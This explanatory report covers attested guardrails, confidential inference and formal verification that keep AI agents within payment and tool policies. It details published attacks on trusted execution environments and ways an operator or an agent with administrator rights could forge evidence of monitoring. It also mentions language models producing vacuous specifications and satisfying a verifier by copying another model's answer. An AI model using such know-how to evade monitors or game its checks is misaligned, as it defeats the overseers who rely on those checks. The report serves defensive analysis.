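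Two details of the experiment weaken the proof further. An outside company ran Llama Guard, so the measurement covered the code that called the model but not the model itself. In the version that let users request proofs in a chat, the commitment left out the user's input. That proof ties the guardrail to the answer but not to the question, so if the answer is just "yes", the proof doesn't show what the user asked.

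The most useful feature for the supplier may be that every message can include proof that it passed through the monitor. If the supplier rejects messages without this proof, the manufacturer gains nothing by sending messages that bypass the monitor.

### Attesting a model's test results and history

A proof of guardrail covers the checker but not the agent's model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to attest to the model itself. It handles the case where an auditor wants to test a company's model, but the company won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the test questions in case the company trains on them. Both encrypt their material and send it to a TEE that neither can look into. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that binds the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Later, a TEE that serves the model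 to users checks that the loaded model has the right hash, and signs each response together with the prompt and the score.

This is useful because further training can undo a model's refusals. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the company can't present a score from before the retraining as the new model's score.

The prototype allowed the tested model to differ from the one served. Nitro Enclaves have no GPU and limited memory, so the group tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B. Under the protocol, a company may serve the full model and show that the tested version is a compressed copy of it. The attestation proves that the tested model was compressed from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On MMLU, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the TEE, compared with 58.9% for the full model on a GPU.

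Processing 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and $0.12 on a GPU. The TEE was about 10% slower than the ordinary processor, and it cost about twice as much mainly because it needed a larger machine. Most of the cost difference between the TEE and the GPU comes from running a language model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using a confidential GPU could reduce the overhead to about five times.

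PAL\*M, a system from Chantasantitam and colleagues, uses a confidential GPU and can attest that a certain dataset was used to fine-tune a model, that a model got a certain score, or that it gave a certain response to a prompt. For a single response, the signed report binds together hashes of the prompt, the model, the response and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into fragments), along with the GPU's attestation token.

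Training data presents a special difficulty. The dataset may be too large for protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the host could change a record between two readings. An ordinary hash taken along the way would depend on the order. PAL\*M instead multiplies together the hashes of the records it actually reads:

$$\mathrm{MSH} = \prod_i h(\text{record}_i \,\|\, i)^{n_i} \bmod q$$

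Here *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times the program reads record *i*, and *q* is a very large prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. Each hash also includes the record's number, so the host can't return record 7 when the program requests record 3.

Attestation took up at most 2.3% of the total time when fine-tuning three models of four to eight billion parameters. It added proportionally much more to a single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, raising the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, because the system first has to hash about 15 gigabytes of weights. In a session of 50 prompts, the system hashed the weights once, and the total rose from 227 to 256 seconds. Both the attested and the unattested runs took place inside a confidential virtual machine, so these figures exclude any time added by the virtual machine itself.

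A purely mathematical proof that a certain model produced an output would remove the need to trust a chip maker. But according to MIRI, generating such a proof slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, which explains the interest in hardware.

### Confidential inference and Private Cloud Compute

AI companies have adopted TEEs mainly to keep secrets. The design from Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, protects a model's weights from theft and users' data from the host. It is a reference design without measurements. The program in the TEE is a general-purpose loader that receives the encrypted weights, runs the model and must not pass the weights or the data to anyone. The model's owner, the host and the users all need to trust this loader, so one party builds it from shared source code and the others repeat the build and compare the results.

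The same arrangement could tie a model to its monitor. If the key server releases the decryption key for the weights only to a loader that includes the monitor, someone who steals the encrypted weights can't run the model without the monitor.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's own device. Apple promised in its announcement, as reposted at ComputerBase, that a device would send data to a server only after the server had attested that it was running publicly listed software. Apple also gave outside researchers tools to inspect the software and check the public log of releases, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

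These measures restrict what Apple can do with the data, but not what the model may answer. At first, the system ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's own infrastructure, so users had to rely on Apple for the hardware as well as the service. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that it has since expanded to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a permanent record of every machine in use there. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen signing key would not be enough to fake the evidence.

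## How have trusted execution environments been broken?

The payment program is safe on a rented machine only if nobody tampers with the memory chips, the processor and its firmware have no exploitable flaw, the measurement covers everything that affects the program, and only the chip maker can certify a signing key. Researchers have broken the first three assumptions in practice, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Outsiders can hardly check the fourth.

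### Reading encrypted memory

Someone who taps the wires to a TEE's memory chips sees only scrambled values, but on current server processors the encryption is deterministic. For a given key *K*, the scrambled value *c* depends only on the address *a* and the content *m*:

$$c = E_K(a, m)$$

The same content at the same address therefore looks the same every time. Suppose the payment program writes "yes" or "no" to a fixed address after each signature check. An observer sees two patterns at that address, notices which one comes before an outgoing payment, and can then read every later result without knowing *K*.

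Encrypting each write with a changing counter would prevent this, but the processor would then have to store and check the counters. Intel's earlier enclaves on PCs had stronger encryption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that Intel weakened the encryption on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues showed that memory signals can be recorded with equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. Using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, they built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and copies the signals to a recorder. They also needed control of the host's operating system to make sure that the data they wanted passed through the one module they were watching.

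Their main target was a small Intel program that runs in an enclave on each machine and holds a key certified by Intel. All of that machine's attestation depends on this key. To sign something, the program multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret one-time number *k*. It saves time by preparing a table of multiples, cutting *k* into chunks and looking up one entry for each chunk. The group worked out what each table entry looked like in encrypted form and matched the lookups against that list. If the chunks are four bits long, each lookup gives away four bits, and 64 lookups give away a 256-bit number. In this type of signature, anyone who knows *k* can calculate the private key *d*:

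$$d = \frac{s\,k - z}{r} \bmod n$$

Here *r* and *s* make up the signature, *z* is a hash of the signed message and *n* is a public constant. The attack needed only one signature.

With the key, the group could sign a report containing any measurement on any computer, even one without a TEE. The key came from fully updated machines. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust status, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

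The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential mode for GPUs. The group presented genuine evidence from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran a language-model interface with no TEE protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. Normally, software inside the confidential virtual machine confirms the link between the processor and the GPU, but an attacker who can forge the processor's report doesn't need to run that software. A machine's owner could use this method to make a monitoring model appear protected while reading its data and rewriting its answers.

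On AMD's newest server chips, the group extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature stops host software from viewing the encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone tapping the wires. This result is as bad for the manufacturer as a forged report, because the payment program holds a signing key, and an attacker who has that key can sign payment orders without using the program.

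*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a three-minute attack, while the Ritual engineer says it takes about 15 minutes. A technician on a maintenance visit would have enough time in either case.

### Memory that forgets an update

TEE.fail extended WireTap, which had attacked Intel servers with the older DDR4 memory a month earlier. Both attacks watch encrypted traffic, and WireTap took under 45 minutes to obtain a key for forging reports. Battering RAM, published at about the same time, changes the traffic instead. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through the second address. AMD's firmware looks for such duplicates when the machine starts, but Battering RAM creates them later.

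The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports a further attack from September 2026. DDRop uses an interposer that silently discards selected writes, so the processor keeps reading old encrypted data as if it were current. The interposer costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and the attacker again needs software control of the server and brief physical access.

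DDRop could leave the payment program with outdated running totals, which it uses to catch split payments. SEV-SNP's ownership table stops the hypervisor from putting an old page back, but it only records where a page belongs and can't show whether the memory chip stored the latest version. If the chip never receives the new total, the old one still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to take full control of a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation. SEV-SNP also lacks a freshness check, but the attack's effect on it is more limited.

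### Whether physical attacks should count

AMD and Intel regard these attacks as outside what their products promise to stop. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms concerned. The weakness will last as long as these processors do because, as Intel told Chuang and colleagues, a microcode update, which changes the processor's internal instructions, can't change the memory encryption.

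The vendors' position is consistent but odd. As Asad and colleagues explain, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. A customer is therefore supposed to distrust that company's software while trusting the company not to open the server case.

For a manufacturer that rents from a large cloud company, this is fairly reasonable. The main danger is a hacked hypervisor or a dishonest administrator working remotely, and guards and biometric locks protect the data centre. A supplier who relies on Rule C is in a much worse position if the manufacturer runs the monitor on its own premises, because the manufacturer then has a motive to cheat, physical access to the machine and all the time it needs. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, which had adopted TEEs so that nobody would have to trust the machines' owners.

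### Attacks through the host's software

Vendors promise protection against the host's software, so a successful attack by that software means the product has failed. Several such attacks appeared in 2026, all against AMD products.

StackWarp, described in The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. A malicious host that runs its own code on the same processor core as the protected machine can shift that machine's stack pointer, which a program uses to find its working data and the point where it continues after a subroutine. The host can thus redirect a program without reading its memory. In the payment program, this might skip the signature check, and the launch measurement would still be correct. The researchers, from the CISPA institute in Germany, also recovered a private key from one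 faulty signature. AMD released microcode updates for its main server processors in July and October 2025, before the flaw became public.

Another group of attacks exploits the order in which a machine starts up. The host's firmware configures the routes data takes around the chip, and AMD's security processor then uses those routes to set up the table that protects memory. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack in which researchers at ETH Zurich diverted the setup data, leaving the table incorrectly configured. The host could then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* attributes the flaw to a missing check in the security processor's firmware and lists firmware fixes.

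XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes a second route that was still open. The attacker redirects the security processor's reads and writes from memory to a device they control. The device returns the expected answers, so the startup checks succeed while the real table stays uninitialized. As with the first route, the attacker can then access protected memory and forge reports.

Unlike the physical attacks, software attacks of this kind can usually be remedied with a firmware update. The customer then checks the attestation report for the new version. AMD handled an earlier flaw in how microcode signatures were checked this way. The remedy fails if the attacker can forge the version number.

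### The root seed of EPYC Milan

AMD tried to make such forgery impossible. Each chip contains a secret root seed, and the security processor derives a different signing key for each firmware version by hashing the seed repeatedly:

$$S_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad S_{v-1} = \mathrm{Hash}(S_v)$$

Firmware with version number *v* receives only a key based on *S<sub>v</sub>*. It can calculate the values for older versions by hashing further, but it can't reverse the hash to get the values for newer ones. An attacker who takes over version 3 can therefore produce reports only for version 3 or older, which the customer rejects as out of date.

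*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes a two-step attack that defeated this design on EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. The attack required administrator control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, but no physical access.

The first step, called MilanLaunchy, returns the machine to old firmware. On Milan, AMD's signature covered only the encrypted firmware. Shen and Qin tampered with the decryption key, which changed the decrypted firmware while keeping the signature valid. This let them run their own code on the security processor. This alone achieves little because the code gets only the seed value for the oldest version.

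The second step, BadFuse, recovers the root seed. The seed is stored in microscopic fuses, which the chip makes unreadable after startup, but AMD left them writable. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so writing a 1 changes the derived key only if the bit was 0. Anyone who can write a bit and compare the keys can therefore learn the bit's original value. Shen and Qin also found that they could get the seed by replacing the public key that the chip uses to check firmware. They can then label their own firmware as version 255, for which the chip releases the top of the chain.

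An attacker who has the root seed can calculate the chip's signing key for every firmware version, including ones that AMD hasn't released. Customers can therefore no longer rely on their check of that chip's firmware version.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) says the first step is a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. It lists the EPYC 7003 series, its embedded versions and the Threadripper PRO 59x5 WX workstation processors. The bulletin doesn't discuss BadFuse, but Shen and Qin reproduce a private reply from AMD in which an internal expert saw no need for action because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy.

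That reply is weak because the newer firmware is safe only while it stays installed, and a malicious host can put the old version back. The chip's permanent startup code doesn't prevent this. AMD's versioned keys were supposed to make such a rollback harmless, but the BadFuse attack defeats them. Later processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step. Customers can tell the generations apart by their certificates and refuse reports from Milan chips.

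### Settings that the measurement leaves out

A host can sometimes change what a program does without attacking the hardware. Suppose the payment program reads its limit from a setting that the host supplies at startup. The host can raise the limit from $10,000 to $10 million, and the measurement will still match because the program itself is unaltered.

Trail of Bits, a security company, found problems of this type when it audited Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. According to a fellow at MIRI, whose post doesn't necessarily reflect the organization's views, the audit heavily emphasized incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. The measurement has to include start-up arguments, environment variables and the switches that turn features on and off. The fellow thinks leaving out such things is perhaps the most likely way for a deployment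 to fail.

Some of these inputs are easy to overlook, such as the tables describing the hardware that the host gives a virtual machine when it starts. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest's operating system runs with access to all its memory, including the encrypted part. The BadAML attack uses these programs to insert malicious code. The Ritual engineer writes that Google's cloud delivers the tables through an unmeasured channel and publishes no signed reference values for them, so a customer has nothing to compare them with.

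Hashes of AI models can have similar gaps. Two models that behave differently could share a hash if it covers the weights but not their order, or if the program computes it before converting the weights to a compressed format.

Even a complete measurement covers only the launch. An attacker who later takes over the operating system can swap a library or switch the monitor off, and a monitor on the disk may never have run. The company Tinfoil reduces this risk with a small measured program that runs first, enforces a configuration file that the measurement also covers, gathers the evidence from the GPUs and adds the results to the signed report. Removing tools the application doesn't need, such as remote login and package managers, also helps because an intruder could use them to change the system.

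### Trust in the chip maker's keys

Anyone who controls AMD's or Intel's certification keys can forge a report without finding a flaw. They can create a signing key, certify it as belonging to a genuine chip and sign any report with it, and no customer could distinguish that report from a real one. As Asad and colleagues put it, a customer exchanges trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

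The Ritual engineer considers how a government might use this. In 2023, the United States issued over 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. If the government used one letter to get a chip's keys from its maker and another to get the cloud company's help, it could impersonate the protected machine. The engineer calls the part about the chip maker speculative, since it assumes that AMD and Intel keep the keys after manufacture. Most companies can probably accept this risk, but two rival states that want to verify an AI treaty can't, at least if all the chip makers are in one of them.

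Open chip designs would help with part of the problem. Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the fuses because AMD publishes nothing about how it protects the seed. If the design had been public, other specialists could have looked for the missing write protection years earlier. The MIRI fellow points to OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, which produce open designs for security chips, and notes that some are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

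A buyer still has to verify that the factory built the published design. Publishing the design also wouldn't make deterministic encryption safer or settle who creates the keys. One proposal is to derive each chip's key from tiny random variations in its silicon, so that no manufacturer has to generate and install it. The Ritual engineer describes a four-year research programme for a signing chip of this kind and thinks a complete open TEE is years away.

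### The machine that nobody attested

An attestation report for one program can't rule out other programs running elsewhere, or even on the same machine. The hypervisor can start a second virtual machine that has no monitor, and the first can't detect it because the hardware isolates them from each other.

Rule A still holds in this case. A second, unmonitored agent can't pay anyone, because the bank accepts only orders signed with the payment program's key. But this doesn't protect rules that can be broken without such a key. For example, a company could violate a treaty limiting the training of powerful models by showing inspectors thousands of compliant machines and doing the prohibited training on the rest.

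The MIRI fellow estimates how small the rest could be. Take 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. If 1% of that capacity goes unreported, the time needed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, is:

$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{0.01 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

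The fellow's figure of about 100 days is therefore roughly right, but it assumes that the GPUs run at peak speed without a break. At 40% of peak, a more realistic rate for training, the same work would take about 290 days. If the GPUs ran at peak speed for a year, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of this one data centre's capacity to rule out 10<sup>24</sup> hidden operations.

Inspectors could compare the declared work with the site's electricity use and network traffic, or repeat a random sample of declared computations. They could also demand a quick calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. The fellow lists these as possibilities and says there is no settled design for combining them.

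### Tying the chip to a guarded building

TEE.fail would matter less if customers could confirm that their machine is in a guarded data centre, but ordinary attestation doesn't show a machine's location. The Ritual engineer notes that anyone can download the firmware Google uses for its confidential virtual machines and run it on a suitable computer in a basement. The Intel TDX report from that computer looks just like one from Google's data centre.

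SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. With all seven, an attacker could get a client to check a legitimate server and then encrypt its data for a malicious one. The flaw affects WhatsApp's Private Processing, among other systems. Putting the connection's key into the signed report is necessary, but it may not be enough when one of the machines involved is compromised.

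In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second signature from the cloud company that owns the building. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate component that also records what the machine loaded at startup. If the cloud company certifies the TPM, a customer can demand two reports, one rooted in Intel's keys and one in the cloud company's, and check that their measurements agree. A server in someone's basement would have no matching report from the cloud company. The group built a prototype on Intel TDX machines in Google's cloud. SEV-SNP can't yet support the scheme because it doesn't record measurements after launch.

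The customer still has to trust the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. This argument holds for an ordinary customer's invoices but is less certain when a government is pressing the company to cooperate.

A simpler measure is a list of approved processors. Someone confirms that particular chips are in a secure place, and key servers release secrets only to those chips. A key stolen from an unlisted chip is then useless, although one stolen from a listed chip still works. An alliance also called Proof of Cloud has begun to compile such a list, with human witnesses verifying each processor. The Ritual engineer doubts that this can scale and reports that the list can't yet be searched. Intel has published a format for hosting companies to sign for the chips they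 own, but the tools weren't ready when the engineer wrote, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

### What the operator can do and what the agent can do

Most of these attacks are open to the hosting company but not to the AI agent:

| Weak point | What the attacker needs | Operator | Agent that can only use its tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory traffic (TEE.fail, WireTap, Battering RAM, DDRop) | Physical access and control of the host's software | Yes | No |
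| Processor and firmware (StackWarp, Fabricked, Mior, BadFuse) | Administrator control of the host | Yes, on vulnerable machines | Only after taking over the host |
| Unmeasured settings | Control over how the program starts | Yes | Only if it manages deployments |
| Unattested second machine | Spare hardware and a copy of the model | Yes | Only if it can start machines and copy the model |
| Bugs in the checker | Permission to send it requests | Yes | Yes |

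Whether an agent could carry out the attacks in the table's middle rows depends on its job. A purchasing agent has no reason to hold administrator rights on a server, but an agent that maintains a company's servers may have them from the start, and could then attempt every software attack in the table. The payment program should therefore run on a host that the agent doesn't administer.

The last row applies to any agent. The payment program has to read the agent's requests, and a request that triggers a bug could give the agent control of the program and the bank key inside it. The TEE doesn't stop such a request, because it arrives through the channel meant for requests.

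## What does a proof about the software around the model guarantee?

Testing finds some of the bugs that would let a malformed request take over the payment program, but it can't cover every request an agent might send. A proof can, by treating the request as an unknown and showing that the program behaves correctly for every possible value. Moon and Varshney apply this idea to the software through which agents act, and call the method containment verification.

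### The model as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The programmer states what each part of a program must achieve, and Dafny either proves that the code achieves it or reports an error. In the proof, the AI model is a procedure with no body. The proof specifies only the type of value the procedure returns, called `Action`, so it has to cover every value of that type, an approach known as "havoc". The proof doesn't include the model's training, its aims or the text it has read.

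The type determines which requests the software accepts. For the payment program, a request could consist of an account, an invoice number, an amount and an optional signature. The type has no field for arguments, so the model can't submit one for making an exception to Rule A.

Havoc even covers things that no attacker could do, such as filling the signature field with a valid signature that no human issued. The proof can therefore show only that every large payment carried a signature that passes the check. The claim that nobody can produce such a signature without the private key remains a cryptographic assumption. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a design for verifying agents' actions as they run, lists assumptions of this kind separately from assumptions about how people deploy the system. This separation is useful because different people have to check the two kinds.

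### States, events and the policy

The proof describes the software as a transition system with five parts:

$$\mathcal{T} = (S,\ A,\ E,\ s^0,\ \rightarrow)$$

*S* is the set of states the software can be in, *A* the set of actions the model can request, *E* the set of events (effects on the outside world) and *s*<sup>0</sup> the starting state. The arrow stands for the possible steps. In the step

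$$s \xrightarrow[a]{\ e\ } s'$$

the software is in state *s*, receives the request *a*, causes the event *e* and moves to state *s′*. Every state must have at least one step for every action, so the software always has some response, even if it is only a refusal. A refusal counts as an event with no effect.

The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) that every step must meet. For Rule A it could be:

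$$\Pi_A(s,a,e,s'):\quad e = \mathrm{Paid}(k,n,x)\ \wedge\ x > 10{,}000\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Signed}(a,k,n,x)$$

Here *k* is the account, *n* the invoice and *x* the amount in dollars. "Signed" means the request includes a valid signature for exactly those details. Refusing a request always meets the policy, because no money is paid. A program that refuses every request would therefore meet it too, so the manufacturer needs ordinary tests to find out whether invoices get paid.

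### Two descriptions and three conditions

The details of real code make it hard to see whether the code follows a policy. The usual solution is to write a much simpler description of the software, prove that the description follows the policy, and then prove that the real program never does anything the description doesn't allow. This second proof is called a refinement proof.

Let *M* be the simple model and *I* the implementation. A relation *R* pairs their states and a relation *Q* pairs their events. Moon and Varshney require three things:

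- **R1, matching starts.** The two starting states form a pair in *R*.
- **R2, matching steps.** Take any paired states and any step of the implementation from there. The model must have a step for the same action that causes a paired event and leads to a paired state.
- **R3, matching safety.** Whenever the model's step obeys the model's policy, the paired step of the implementation must obey the real policy.

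$$\Pi_M(\text{step of the model})\ \Rightarrow\ \Pi_I(\text{paired step of the implementation})$$

A rounding mistake shows why R3 is needed. Suppose the payment program stores amounts to the cent but drops the cents before comparing them with the $10,000 limit, so an unsigned request for $10,000.99 gets through. If the simple model works in whole dollars, *Q* pairs this payment with one of $10,000, which the model allows without a signature, so R2 holds. R3 fails because the model's step satisfies its policy while the real payment is 99 cents over the limit. Dafny would therefore reject the proof, whereas tests with $9,999 and $10,001 would both give the right result and miss the mistake.

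### The soundness proof

The main theorem has two premises: that the simple model obeys its policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions, and that the implementation refines the model. It follows from these that the implementation obeys the real policy at every step, whatever the AI does.

The proof is an induction over the steps of a run. Take any run of the implementation, with actions *a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on:

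1. By R1, the run begins in a state that has a partner in the model.
2. Suppose the partners still match after *i* steps. The implementation now receives *a<sub>i</sub>* and takes a step. By R2, the model can take a paired step for the same *a<sub>i</sub>*, after which the states match again.
3. Repeating this builds a complete run of the model with exactly the same actions. By the first premise, every step of that run obeys the model's policy.
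4. By R3, every step of the implementation obeys the real policy.

The third step relies on havoc. The model is safe for all sequences of actions, so this step requires no knowledge of the sequence the AI chose.

For Rule A, the first premise comes down to three cases. The amount is at most $10,000, or it is larger and the signature is valid, or it is larger and the signature is missing or invalid. The simple model pays in the first two cases and refuses in the third, so it obeys the policy in each, and the three cases cover every possible request. With the rounding mistake corrected, a short run looks like this:

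| Request | Implementation | Simple model | Why the step obeys Rule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000, unsigned | pays 400,000 cents | pays $4,000 | The amount is below the limit |
| $12,000, unsigned | refuses | refuses | No money moves |
| $12,000, signed | pays 1,200,000 cents | pays $12,000 | The signature is valid |

Rules that depend on the past are harder. If each approval may count only once, the program has to record used approvals in a list, and the proof needs an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here, the invariant would be that the list contains every approval used so far.

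### What it took to verify seL4

Most of the work in the best-known proof of this type went into invariants. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) verified a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full access to the hardware. They, too, assumed nothing about the programs outside the kernel. In their formal model, a user's program can change any memory it can access in any way, so the proof covers "benign, buggy, or malicious" behaviour.

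The seL4 proof links three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification, a detailed one generated from a prototype, and 8,700 lines of C code. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 went into proving seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that others could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take six person-years.

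Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the kernel's C code, and the proof then exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or missed updates, but even these could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Changed code can take a lot of work to re-verify. One new feature added less than 5% to the code but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year. A manufacturer that changes its payment rules every quarter would want a program whose rules are easy to separate from the rest of the code.

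The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, hardware, cache management, start-up code and assembly code were correct. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. The other 1,200 lines are start-up code, and the kernel has a further 600 lines of unverified assembly code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes later proofs that cover access control and information flow and extend to the compiled binary, which removes the need to assume that the compiler is correct.

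### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney had language models do most of this work. They verified part of PocketFlow, a deliberately tiny agent framework that represents an agent's task as a graph. Each node does one job and then returns the name of the edge to follow next. The verified part is the loop that moves from node to node, with an interface of four action types. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside a set workspace, call only tools on a list, and take a limited number of steps.

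Moon and Varshney used a seven-phase pipeline in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs. They ran it on two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every proof in all four runs and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the graph. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. When they gave the compiled Python program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

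That is far less work than 20 person-years, but PocketFlow is far simpler than an operating system kernel. The pipeline has not yet been shown to handle a framework with dozens of action types, which Moon and Varshney name as the next step.

Even this small policy could contain mistakes. In the published theorem, the file rule tests whether the path starts with the workspace's name. The path `/work/../bank/password` starts with `/work`, but the two dots mean "go up one level", so it leads outside the workspace. Unless other code resolves the dots first, the agent could read the bank password without breaking the proven rule.

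### A rule about an empty list

A language model that writes both a specification and its proof might produce a specification that merely describes what the code already does. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety rules. They called this the information barrier, and also ran the pipeline without it for comparison. Each result then had to pass three gates:

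- **Resolution.** Dafny can read the specification and finds no type errors.
- **Vacuity.** The proof fails if someone strips out its invariant and its reasoning.
- **Discrimination.** The proof fails if a language model plants a plausible error in it.

The document workflow got past all three with a rule that restricted nothing. The workflow keeps a list of the documents it has read and may read only approved ones, but the fixed template for safety rules had fields only for tool calls and permitted tools, not for documents. Behind the barrier, the model treated each document as a tool call that had to be on the permitted list, and this rule did restrict which documents the workflow could read.

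Without the barrier, the model could distinguish documents from tool calls, so it left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the permitted list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls. Dafny proved it, but no proven rule governed which documents the agent read. The gates didn't detect this because they damage the proof as a whole and check whether it fails, without checking whether each safety rule ever has anything to apply to. Moon and Varshney suggest adding that check.

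Rules that are only trivially true are an old problem. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) quotes a report from IBM's hardware verification that about 20% of formulas were typically trivially valid in the first runs, and that trivial validity always pointed to a real problem.

A common way to look for weak specifications is to put faults into the program and see whether the proof still goes through. Amaral and Mendes (2025) tried this on 794 real Dafny programs in *MutDafny*. They examined some of the undetected faults by hand and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. A proof can also succeed because a language model cheated. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one model writes a specification and another is supposed to write matching code independently. The second can satisfy the checker by calling the first one's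 answer, so the researchers search for such calls and discount those cases.

### What people still have to trust

For Rule A, Moon and Varshney's list of trusted parts would look like this:

| Trusted part | What it must do | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Express what the manufacturer wants | The limit has an extra zero |
| Relations between model and program | Pair each state and event with the right partner | A payment of 10,000 euros counts as $10,000 |
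| Complete mediation | Turn every real effect into an event in the model | The agent finds the bank password and pays directly |
| Code that converts the AI's text into an action | Produce an action and do nothing else | It executes a command hidden in the text |
| Dafny's proof checker and compiler | Accept only valid proofs and translate the code correctly | The Python program differs from the verified one |

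The proof doesn't cover the operating system, the hardware or concurrency. The theorem describes a machine that handles one request at a time. If two requests with the same single-use approval arrive at the same time, a program that handles them in parallel might check both before it marks the approval as used, and pay twice.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked at which trusted parts fail in practice. They examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. Several would matter a great deal in a payment program:

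- **One request became two.** A system separated commands with line breaks but didn't check for line breaks inside a client's text. A client could therefore slip in a second command. If the payment program builds its bank orders this way, a supplier could hide another payment in an invoice number, and the proof would count only one.
- **A crash counted as success.** When the prover crashed, a build tool for the system IronFleet reported that the program had passed. It would have passed any program, even one that asserted a falsehood.
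- **The specification left out duplicates.** Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off its protection against carrying out a request twice, and the proof still went through. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and had never meant to promise this. An accountant who assumed otherwise could pay an invoice twice.

The study also contains the best evidence in favour of verification. In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the procedures that keep the copies consistent. One year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs. As they point out, the verified and unverified systems differ too much for a direct comparison of totals, and three research prototypes are a small sample. Still, the bugs in the verified systems were concentrated in interface code that is typically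 a few hundred lines long, short enough to test thoroughly. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no bugs in its connecting layer. Moon and Varshney's proof follows IronFleet's style and also uses Dafny.

### Does the guarantee hold for more capable models?

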